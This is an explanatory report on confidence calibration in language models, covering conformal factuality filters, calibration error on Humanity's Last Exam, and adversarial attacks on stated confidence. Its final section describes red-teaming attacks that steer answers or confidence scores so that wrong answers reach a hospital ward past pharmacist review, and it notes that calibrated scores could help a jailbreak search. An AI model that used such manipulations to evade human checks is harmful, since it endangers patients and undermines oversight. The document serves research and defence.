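The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The score of the new question's right option is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The right option is in the set exactly when its score is among the lowest 90, which happens with probability 90%. For general n, the probability is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A poor model has the same coverage as a good one, but larger sets.

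With only eight calibration questions, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the set must include every option. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 questions, true coverage varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%.

Exchangeability fails when deployment differs from calibration, even if the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents read each other's answers. A model was calibrated to 90% coverage while answering alone, but its coverage fell to 74% when it read unanimous wrong answers from the other agents. The usual corrections for a changed mix of inputs can't repair this, because the questions are the same and only the scores have changed.

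### From sets of answers to deleted claims

Nobody could compute or read a set of all plausible biographies. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this problem by treating a vague statement as a set of more specific ones. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for every fuller answer that implies it, including the correct one, which names a farm near Hodgenville. If the correct answer is in the set, the vague statement is true. Deleting claims makes an answer vaguer and its set larger, so all that remains is to decide how much to delete.

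Their filter has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a confidence score. The most successful method has GPT-4 write five more answers and counts how many of them contain the claim.
3. People label the claims in a set of calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the algorithm finds the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true, and stay true at every higher threshold.
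4. The algorithm takes the conformal quantile of these thresholds.
5. For a new answer, the filter deletes every claim that scores below the quantile, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a text.

The proof is the same as for the exam, with thresholds in place of scores. A biography with twenty claims counts as a failure if even one is false, so a 90% guarantee is much stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be right.

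The number of true claims the filter deletes depends on discrimination, or how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. If an answer has claims scored 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the claim scored 3 is false, a threshold that removes it also removes the claim scored 1, even if that claim is true.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers by hand in each of three datasets. About a quarter of the unfiltered biographies were free of false claims, and the filter raised this to about 80% by deleting about half of the claims. Deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 points on questions from Google searches, and deleting a tenth raised it by about as much on mathematics problems. One of the biography prompts was the name John Estes, which several people share. GPT-4 listed a blues guitarist, a politician, a football player and a screenwriter,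 and the filtered answer kept only the guitarist.

To test the guarantee, the researchers split each set of 50 answers in half 1,000 times, calibrating the filter on one half and measuring the result on the other. The average rate matched the target closely, but the rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 points. An operator calibrates only once, so 25 labelled answers are too few to support a safety claim about one particular filter.

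### Coverage for famous and obscure people

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage:

P(correct answer in the set) ≥ 1 − α

averaged over all inputs. Conditional coverage requires the same for each input x:

P(correct answer in the set | input = x) ≥ 1 − α

If 95% of filtered answers are free of errors for four-fifths of users and 70% for the remaining fifth, the marginal figure is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%. The smaller group gets false claims in 30% of its answers, three times the overall rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which a doctor's prediction intervals can have 95% marginal coverage and be wrong for every patient under 25, if the intervals for older patients are right often enough to compensate.

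Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, looked for such a gap in biographies. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to write one for each of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and a language model checked each claim against Wikipedia. They measured fame by views of each person's page in January 2023, calibrated on 5,890 biographies, tested on 2,500 and repeated the calibration and testing 200 times. With Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold, filtered biographies were substantially less likely to be correct for less famous people, who were probably rarer in GPT-3.5-Turbo's training data.

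Cherian and colleagues reduced the gap by letting the threshold depend on page views. They fitted a smooth curve through the calibration thresholds, so that the filter was stricter where the model made more mistakes. The error rate then stayed close to the target for both famous and obscure people. The new filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, so answers about obscure people became shorter instead of less reliable.

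The evidence for people with fewer than 100 page views is limited because they made up only 1.5% of the dataset, or about 37 test answers in each trial. The filter also allowed up to three false claims per biography, because the confidence scores did not separate true claims from false ones well enough for a stricter rule. When the filter had to remove every false claim and still keep most of the text, it could rarely offer more than a 50% probability that no false claims remained.

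### The cost in deleted text

A strict filter can delete most of a medical answer. Cherian and colleagues took several thousand health questions from public datasets, had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer them and counted a claim as true if a reference answer supported it. Physicians wrote some of the reference answers and language models wrote others, so the labels are imperfect. The filter kept 24% of the claims on average when it used the scores from repeated answers and had a 90% guarantee of leaving no unsupported claims. The researchers then trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the figure to 39%.

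They also tried setting a target for how much text to keep and letting the guarantee vary. For each question, the filter used a probability, between 50% and 85%, at which it was predicted to keep at least 70% of the claims. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, the model wrote an answer that the 90% filter deleted almost entirely. A 63% filter kept nearly all of it, but at that level more than a third of such answers contain an unsupported claim.

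The variable probability is a confidence score for the filtered answer, and Cherian and colleagues prove that it is calibrated within named groups, such as medical fields. The operator can therefore choose a strict guarantee, which leaves little text, or keep most of the text and accept a weaker, calibrated probability.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to predict a suitable threshold from the meaning of the prompt. They divide each claim's score by the prediction and then apply the ordinary conformal step. When they calibrated on questions about inventions and landmarks together, using Mistral 7B, a single threshold deleted too much from the invention answers and too little from the landmark answers. The adaptive threshold brought both categories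 close to the target, but the proof covers only the average over both categories.

Their comparison of how well six scores pick out false claims helps explain the heavy deletions. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On Mistral 7B, the best score reached 0.36, while random scores reached 0.19. When a score ranks many false claims above true ones, any threshold strict enough to remove those false claims also removes the true ones ranked below them.

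An empty answer contains no false claims, so the guarantee counts it as a success. If a filter empties 60% of answers and 75% of the rest are correct, it meets a 90% target (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9), but a quarter of the non-empty answers contain an error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore report the share of non-empty answers and their accuracy separately. They tested filters on models that receive reference documents with each question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). At high target levels, many filtered answers were empty or had too little information to be useful. The guarantee also failed when the questions differed from the calibration data or when distracting material was present.

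Mathematical reasoning adds another difficulty. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as factual if each remaining claim follows from the truth on its own, so in a proof the filter could keep a true step and delete the earlier step that justified it.

### Exact coverage for each prompt

Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for each prompt only by returning sets that carry almost no information. The argument compares our world with one that is identical except that the right answer to one prompt, absent from the calibration data, is chosen at random from all possible answers. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method must return the same sets in both. In the second world, a set contains the right answer 90% of the time only if it includes 90% of all possible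 answers on average, so the sets in our world must be that large too.

If the answer can be any number, the average prediction set is infinitely wide. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014).

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, August 2026) derives the same limit from classical statistics. It treats a prediction set as the candidate answers that a statistical test does not reject. With 90% coverage, the test rejects the right answer at most 10% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it rejects a random candidate, and high power keeps the sets small.

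A theorem from 1955 shows that a test's power, its chance of rejecting a false hypothesis, is at most its permitted error rate plus the distance between the two hypotheses, a measure of how easily data could tell them apart. For coverage at every prompt, the hypothesis under test must include the possibility that this prompt's answer is random. The distance is therefore zero, and the test rejects a random candidate at most 10% of the time. On average, the answer sets are therefore no smaller than those of a method that ignores the data and returns every possible answer with probability 90% and no answer otherwise.

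The proof assumes that the prompt has no chance of appearing in the calibration data. This is not quite true of real prompts, but the same inequality gives nearly the same result for rare ones. If a prompt makes up one in a million of all prompts and there are 10,000 labelled answers, the chance that it appears among them is at most 1%, so the average set must still contain at least 89% of possible answers. A prompt that users send constantly can avoid this limit because it can have its own calibration set.

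A factuality filter's calibration data can't rule out that every claim in the answer to one unseen prompt is false. If they all are, only an empty answer is free of errors, so the filter must return one at least 90% of the time to meet its guarantee. The calibration data look the same whether or not the claims are true, so the filter must return an empty answer that often however good the original answer is.

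### Coverage for every group of 1%

A weaker requirement is 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 1% of inputs. Barber and colleagues show that marginal coverage of 99.9% is enough. The method then misses at most 0.1% of all inputs, so even if every miss falls in a single group that makes up 1% of inputs, it misses at most 10% of that group. In general, marginal coverage of 1 − αδ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up a share δ or more of inputs.

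Their main theorem is that no method does essentially better, because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think to name. Suppose that each input has one right answer and that a method always misses the same 0.2% of inputs. Those inputs and another 0.8% form a group of 1% with only 80% coverage. If no input occurs twice in the data, the data can't rule out this case, so a method must keep its total misses to 0.1%.

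The only alternative is to miss at random, so that no group collects the misses. The theorem allows for this with a number c between 0 and 1:

average set size ≥ the minimum over c of [(1 − α) / (1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ)

Here L(q) is the smallest average set size that achieves marginal coverage q when the true distribution is known. At c = 1, the method always returns 99.9% sets. At smaller values of c, it returns larger sets but randomly replaces some with empty sets. For a normally distributed outcome, even the best such mixture is on average less than 1% narrower than the plain 99.9% interval.

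The table shows the drawbacks of this when the target is 90% within every group. The third column gives the width of the interval for a bell curve, relative to an ordinary 90% interval. The last column gives the smallest calibration set for which the conformal quantile exists.

| Smallest group to protect | Marginal coverage needed | Width compared with a 90% interval | Minimum labelled answers |
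|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 99% | 1.6 times | 99 |
| 1% of inputs | 99.9% | 2.0 times | 999 |
| 0.1% of inputs | 99.99% | 2.4 times | 9,999 |

Doubling the width of an interval may be acceptable for a blood pressure forecast, but the loss is probably much greater for text. The medical filter already deleted 61% to 76% of claims to meet a 90% guarantee, and a filter set to 99.9% would have to remove even the most confidently stated false claim from all but one answer in a thousand.

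### Named groups, weights and norms

These theorems apply to guarantees over all possible groups, so researchers have looked for smaller demands that a method can meet.

A guarantee can require coverage only within named groups, as in multicalibration. If the groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calibrate on every sufficiently large group and give each input the widest interval among its groups. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) applies a group guarantee to claim filters that draw on several models, and warns that a filter can meet the guarantee while keeping very few claims.

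The list of groups can't be too flexible. Barber and colleagues measure flexibility with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If the groups can divide almost every set of 2n + 2 points like this, n labelled examples give nothing better than the trivial solution in the table. (This version of the theorem requires coverage for all exchangeable data, a slightly stronger condition.) Rubashevskii and colleagues represent each prompt by 768 numbers. If the groups were all the regions on one side of a flat boundary in this 768-dimensional space, the VC dimension would be 769, and 383 or fewer labelled answers would give only the trivial solution. They compress the representation to 32 numbers before they fit thresholds. The same theorem then rules out only calibration sets of 15 or fewer, but 16 may not be enough.

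Weighted classes generalize named groups. Exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

E[f(X) × (covered − (1 − α))] = 0

for every possible weighting f of the inputs, where "covered" is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 if not. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès proposed requiring this only for a chosen class of weightings. If f is constant, the result is marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the result is coverage within that group. Cherian and colleagues used page views, their squares and their cubes for the biographies, which gives a guarantee without any sharp boundary between famous and obscure.

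The guarantee also holds if the mix of prompts changes in a way the weights describe. Because page views are in the class, coverage stays at 90% if users start to ask about people in proportion to their page views. Coverage can still be above 90% at some levels of fame and below it at others, if the differences cancel under all the chosen weights.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) builds on the same condition, because a single threshold tends to give easy prompts too much coverage and hard prompts too little. The original method has to solve an optimization problem for every new input, which can take a lot of computation, as *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out.

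The method in Lee and Ren's *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) needs no list of groups or weights. It treats conditional coverage as a function of the input and limits that function's norm, a single number that summarizes its overall size. The L² norm is the square root of the average square, so it penalizes uneven errors.

In the example with a 5% error rate for four-fifths of users and 30% for the rest, the average error rate is 10%, but the L² norm is √(0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30²), or about 14%, so a 10% limit on the norm would rule out this filter. A 10% limit on the average allows up to a third of inputs to have error rates of 30% or more, while the same limit on the L² norm allows at most a ninth. Lee and Ren prove exact control for finite samples without assumptions about the distribution, but only for relaxed versions of conditional coverage, such as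 one that averages over similar inputs. They also don't identify which inputs have the high error rates.

### Online methods and adversarial sequences

All of these guarantees assume that new prompts resemble the calibration data. Online conformal methods drop this assumption by adjusting the threshold after every answer. A simple rule for a filter with claim scores between 0 and 1 is

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (error − 0.1)

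where error is 1 if the filtered answer contained a false claim and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size such as 0.05. The threshold rises by 0.045 after an error and falls by 0.005 after a correct answer, but never goes below 0. Adaptive Conformal Inference, a widely used online method, works on the same principle but adjusts the target error rate instead.

The guarantee follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on probability, so it holds for any sequence of prompts, even if an adversary picks each one after seeing all the previous answers. Above a threshold of 1, the filter deletes everything and can't make an error, so the threshold never exceeds 1.045. Its total rises can't exceed its total falls by more than that, which limits the number of errors in T answers to 0.1 × T + 1.045/0.05. The limit is 1,020 errors (10.2%) in 10,000 answers, but 30 errors (30%) in 100 answers.

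Some online methods also stop the error rate from falling too far below the target. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that this lower limit can make a method miss an answer that an ideal method would have covered.

The rule also needs someone to check every answer for errors. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies safety monitoring, where this kind of labeling is expensive and users may disguise harmful requests. The paper trains a small classifier to sort ordinary prompts into 14 categories and tests it on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 adversarial ones. Accuracy fell from 79% on the ordinary prompts to 59% on the adversarial ones. Coverage stayed above the theoretical bound, but at a higher cost. The method protects the average over a sequence, whereas adversarially robust conformal sets protect a single prediction against small changes to its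 input.

An average over a sequence can hide the same concentration of errors as an average over a population. Suppose every tenth question is about drug interactions, and the filter lets a false claim through on each of those but on none of the others. Over the nine correct answers, the threshold falls by 9 × 0.005 = 0.045. After the wrong one, it rises by 0.045, back to where it started. The long-run error rate is exactly 10%, even though every answer about drug interactions contains a false claim.

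## Humanity's Last Exam: confidence on questions chosen because models fail them

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. The organizers rejected almost every question that leading models could answer. The best model at the time got 13.4% right, and the models' confidence was typically 73 to 89 percentage points too high. The organizers took this as evidence that models fail to recognize the limits of their knowledge, but the way they selected questions would alone make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

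### The filter

Nearly 1,000 experts, mostly academics, wrote questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* and competed for $500,000 in prizes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each question first went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

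Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then selected the best in two rounds. After the release, the organizers removed questions that had known errors or were easy to answer with a web search.

For the evaluation, the organizers told each model to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compared the answer with the official one and extracted the confidence, recording 100% if the model had not given any. The organizers then computed the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

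RMS calibration error = √( Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m)² )

This is ECE with squared gaps, so large gaps count for more. If half the answers have no gap and the other half have a gap of 80 points, ECE is 40 points and the RMS error is 57. The results in the original paper were:

| Model | Part of the filter | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
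| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% | 80 |

### A calibrated model tested on its own failures

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and 900 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If someone keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, its confidence is still 90% but its accuracy is zero. Its calibration error on those questions is therefore 90 percentage points, although the model has not changed.

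Calibration therefore belongs to a model and a population of questions together. Let q(x) be the chance that the model is right on question x, and let w(x) be how many times more common that question is in a new population than in the old one. If a score was calibrated on the old population, its accuracy on the new one is

new accuracy at score p = p + Cov(w, q) / (average w)

where the covariance and the average are over the old questions with score p. The score stays calibrated if the questions that become more common are neither harder nor easier than others with the same score. If they are harder, the covariance is negative and the score becomes overconfident.

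A filter that keeps a question only when the model fails it has w(x) proportional to 1 − q(x), which gives

new accuracy at score p = p − Var(q) / (1 − p)

If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, q is 0 or 1, its variance is p(1 − p), and the new accuracy is zero, as in the example. But models often answer differently on a second attempt. Suppose the model always gets 800 of the 1,000 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 200, so its accuracy is still 90%. The filter keeps about 100 of those 200, and the model gets about 50 of them right the next time. Phan and colleagues attribute the models' non-zero scores on HLE to this kind of noise.

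But the filter probably doesn't explain all the overconfidence. A calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, so 13,000 failures at that level would require 130,000 questions. Contributors made only about 70,000 attempts, so a model calibrated on all of them could have averaged at most 81% confidence on the 13,000 it failed. The four filter models in the table had errors of 83 to 89 points, slightly too high for the filter alone to explain.

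This rough calculation suggests that the models were already overconfident on the contributors' questions before the filter. Some attempts may have been new versions of earlier questions. The reviewers who cut 13,000 questions to 2,500 may also have preferred well-posed questions, and the models may have answered those more confidently.

### Models released after the filter

Selecting questions this way can also affect newer models if they tend to fail on the same questions as the older ones. Suppose a new model is also 90% confident and 90% accurate on the 1,000 questions. If its errors are independent of the old model's, it gets 90 of the 100 remaining questions right and stays calibrated. If half of its 100 errors are on questions the old model also got wrong, it gets only 50 of the remaining questions right, and its calibration error on them is 40 points.

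A question that every model in the filter failed is probably hard for reasons that also apply to later models. Phan and colleagues say some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which are not readily found on the internet, so more training on public text may not help much. Models can also share biases. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models that forecast real events all overestimated the chance that the events would happen.

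Grok 2 was not used to filter the questions, but its accuracy and calibration error were close to GPT-4o's. The filter's effect may have carried over to Grok 2, or Grok 2 may have been a weaker model.

According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling, an updated fork of the test, replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. If the easy questions were the ones current models answered correctly, those models will have higher calibration errors on the new version even if their confidence stays the same.

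### Lower calibration errors in 2026

Calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* have fallen as accuracy has risen. In August 2025, the most accurate entry on Scale AI's leaderboard had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50 points. In November 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points. Calibration errors were listed for 53 of the 55 entries that month. The average error was 80 points for the 22 entries with accuracy below 10%, about 60 for the 20 between 10% and 30%, and 45 for the 11 above 30%.

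Accuracy and calibration error are only loosely related. One entry from August 2025 had an accuracy of 20.3% but a calibration error of 34, a lower error than all but one of the entries with accuracy above 30% in November 2026.

Some of the fall in calibration error also comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that gives every answer 95% confidence has a calibration error of 92 points if it is right 3% of the time and 40 points if it is right 55% of the time, even though it is equally confident in its wrong answers in both cases.

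The published figures place a model's average confidence within one calibration error of its accuracy, because the average gap between the two can't exceed the RMS gap. The table gives this range for the top two entries in November 2026 and for five models that Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article lists with Scale's results from May 2026.

| Entry | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Possible average confidence |
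|---|---|---|---|
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 16% to 94% |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 26% to 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 0% to 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 6% to 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 0% to 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 0% to 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 0% to 91% |

The second-placed entry can't have given 90% confidence to nearly every answer, as the models of early 2025 apparently did, but the figures don't rule this out for the first-placed entry or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Calibration error also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. At 3% accuracy, an error of 89 points could only mean overconfidence, but at 44% accuracy, an error of 38 points could come partly or even entirely from underconfident answers. Overconfidence on HLE has probably fallen, but the calibration errors alone can't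 show by how much.

### Mistakes in the official answers

The filter also keeps questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. Suppose 20 of 1,000 official answers are wrong and a model's true accuracy is 90%. The filter keeps about 98 questions the model actually got wrong and nearly all of the 20 faulty questions, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 17%.

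Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In their later audits, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the official answers in the public set and about 18% of those in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) measured the effect of faulty questions by revising them and testing models on both versions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45. Some of the model's apparent mistakes were therefore errors in the answer key, but most of the calibration error remained after the corrections.

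### Confidence on hard questions and in ordinary use

Phan and colleagues argue that a model with low accuracy should recognize its uncertainty, and that confident wrong answers indicate hallucination. This matters for safety because people most need a warning when a question is hard or new and they can't check the answer.

Research mathematics offers a test of this that does not rely on questions earlier models failed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its probability of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 61.7%, and none was below 50%, but the model resolved only nine conjectures (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every problem 50%.

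The probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, and only two of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%. A mathematician could use the ranking to decide which problems to try first, but should not take the probabilities literally.

HLE's calibration error is also a poor measure of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right. GPT-4o could have had an almost perfect calibration score on HLE by giving every answer a confidence of 3%, but that would have been useless on ordinary questions, most of which it could answer.

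Some models may now be underconfident. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reports tests with colleagues at Princeton on a benchmark of general reasoning and web search. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident at every confidence level, but GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models were underconfident. GPT-5.4 sometimes stated 25% confidence when its success rate was 75%. Kirgis suspects that developers overcorrected after noticing that earlier models were overconfident. An underconfident model causes fewer accidents than an overconfident one, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that poor calibration can lead users to defer unnecessarily.

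Confidence can be very accurate on routine work. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested models on extracting facts from police crash reports, such as whether a vehicle had a defect. One frontier model had a calibration error of 0.27 percentage points. Another frontier model and Jev, which returns probabilities directly, had errors of between 2 and 3 points. These are ECE-style figures on a narrow task, so we can't compare them directly with HLE's RMS errors, but they are far smaller.

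Other unfiltered tests show that calibration doesn't depend on difficulty alone. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on a question-answering task and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), nearly all of the fifteen models were well calibrated on mathematics, but five had worse overall Brier scores than random guessing among four options at 25% confidence. One model was severely overconfident on spatial questions and slightly underconfident on questions with unknowable answers.

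Confidence can be uninformative even on exams written for doctors. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports that ChatGPT-5 had an accuracy of 78.8% after adjusting for guessing, but the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was −0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. HLE's selection of questions that models fail is therefore not the only cause of weak discrimination.

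The size of the calibration error on HLE is a poor guide to calibration in ordinary use, but a test on ordinary use can also miss a problem that HLE would reveal. If expert questions are only a small share of an assistant's traffic, even severe overconfidence on them barely changes its overall calibration error. A safety claim about the assistant's expert answers therefore needs a separate test on a representative sample of expert questions, including ones that models get right.

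## An attacker who targets the confidence score

Humanity's Last Exam uses questions chosen because models fail them, and that choice alone raised the models' calibration errors. Someone who controls part of a model's input can also alter the question itself. Suppose a hospital assistant answers questions about medicines and states its confidence in each answer. Answers with a confidence of 80% or more go straight to the ward, and a pharmacist checks the rest. An attacker who can change the stated confidence can influence which answers the pharmacist checks.

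### What an attacker can gain

A wrong answer with high confidence is the most dangerous result, because it reaches the ward unchecked. The attacker can cause one by making the model answer wrongly while its confidence stays high, or by raising its confidence in an answer that was already wrong.

A right answer with low confidence does less damage. The pharmacist checks it and finds nothing wrong, so the harm is usually a delay of a few minutes. The delay could matter in an emergency, though, and staff who often see right answers with low scores may stop taking the scores seriously.

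An attacker can cause real errors to be missed by lowering the scores of many right answers. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 1,000 score below 80% and 300 of those are wrong. The pharmacists check answers that score below 80% and have time for 1,500 a day. If an attacker pushes another 1,800 right answers below 80%, without changing the scores of any wrong ones, there are 2,800 answers to check. The pharmacists can't tell which scores the attacker changed, so they check 1,500 at random and miss about 139 of the 300 wrong answers.

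### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can lower the confidence percentage a language model states. They ran most of their attacks on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo and repeated some on the larger Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from a medical exam, a set about common misconceptions and a set that requires several steps of reasoning. They obtained the confidence score in four ways: directly, after reasoning, with a separate percentage for each step, or as an average over several attempts.

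Some attackers made small edits, such as typos, synonyms or missing words, and used the model's stated confidence to choose edits that lowered it. A similarity measure limited how far the meaning could change. Other attackers searched for a single phrase to add to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, that would lower confidence on many later questions.

The table shows results for the edits. The first two rows are averages over Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo and cover only the two ways of stating confidence that best resisted attack.

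| Model | Text attacked | Type of edit | Average fall in confidence (points) | Questions where confidence fell | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two smaller models | System prompt | Words | 11.2 | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| Two smaller models | Examples in the prompt | Words | 9.0 | 43.3% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | User's question | Words | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | User's question | Words | 4.8 | 37.9% | 13.3% |
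| GPT-4o | User's question | Words and characters | 6.6 | 46.7% | 25.0% |

The last column is the most worrying for the hospital, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong. In the last row, the attack made a quarter of GPT-4o's right answers wrong but lowered its average confidence by only 6.6 points. Confidence fell most on questions where the answer changed, which helps a pharmacist. But when GPT-4o's confidence fell, it fell by 12 points on average, and an answer that drops from 95% to 83% still goes straight to the ward.

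The added phrases had less consistent effects. On Llama-3-8B, the most effective phrase lowered confidence by 10.3 points on average and by 29.5 points in the worst case. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the average drop was 1.6 points, close to the 0.8-point drop from random words about uncertainty. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

### High confidence in wrong answers

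Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise confidence. They point out that the scores were already too high for such attacks to raise them much. That is a fair reason when the measure is average confidence, but an attacker who wants to avoid the pharmacist only has to raise the scores of a few doubtful answers from 75% to 85%. The scores also shifted by very large amounts when the researchers added phrases asking the models to change how confident they were.

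An attacker may not need to raise confidence. When Obadinma and Zhu used an existing set of adversarial sentences designed to cause wrong answers, accuracy fell but confidence fell by at most 5%. They call this robustness, but for the hospital it means more wrong answers with almost no extra warning. They also deleted words from questions one at a time, starting with the most important. As they deleted more, the answers changed more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value even when most of the question was gone.

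Token probabilities can fail in the same way. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering questions, then replaced that reasoning with text from a different question that led to another answer. Between 92% and 100% of the answers flipped to match the new reasoning, and the models still gave the new answers a probability close to 1. One of the two tasks was to label messages as safe or unsafe.

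Outsiders can't usually write a model's reasoning for it, so this was a diagnostic test, not a realistic attack. But it suggests that an attacker who can steer the reasoning will also get a high confidence score for the wrong answer.

### Defences that change the score

Obadinma and Zhu tested defences on Llama-3-8B against an attack that adds natural-sounding phrases. One defence rewords every prompt before the model reads it. Another, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the results. Neither reduced the attack's effect much.

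The defences also changed the confidence scores of prompts that nobody had attacked. Rewording changed the stated confidence on 34% to 92% of these prompts, depending on the questions and how the model stated its confidence, and SmoothLLM changed it on 72% to 100%. In one setting, rewording raised average confidence on these prompts by 25 points. An operator who adds such a defence therefore has to recalibrate the scores with the defence switched on.

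Filters that look for suspicious text don't change the confidence score, but the two that the researchers tried missed most of the attacked questions. One of them flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, so it works poorly against a phrase that reads naturally.

### Showing the score to users

Better calibration could make some attacks easier. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that an accurate score would help an attacker find the inputs on which a model is closest to changing its decision. Such inputs are promising places to look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules. A badly overconfident model's scores reveal less about where these inputs are. When the researchers sampled answers from the three Qwen3 models, 95% to 100% had a probability above 0.99, so the score would be of little use to an attacker or an operator.

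They suggest keeping calibrated scores internal and using them only to decide which answers to send to a stronger model or a person. They did not test the argument, but Obadinma and Zhu's results give it some support. Attacks guided by the model's stated confidence lowered that confidence more than attacks that ignored it.

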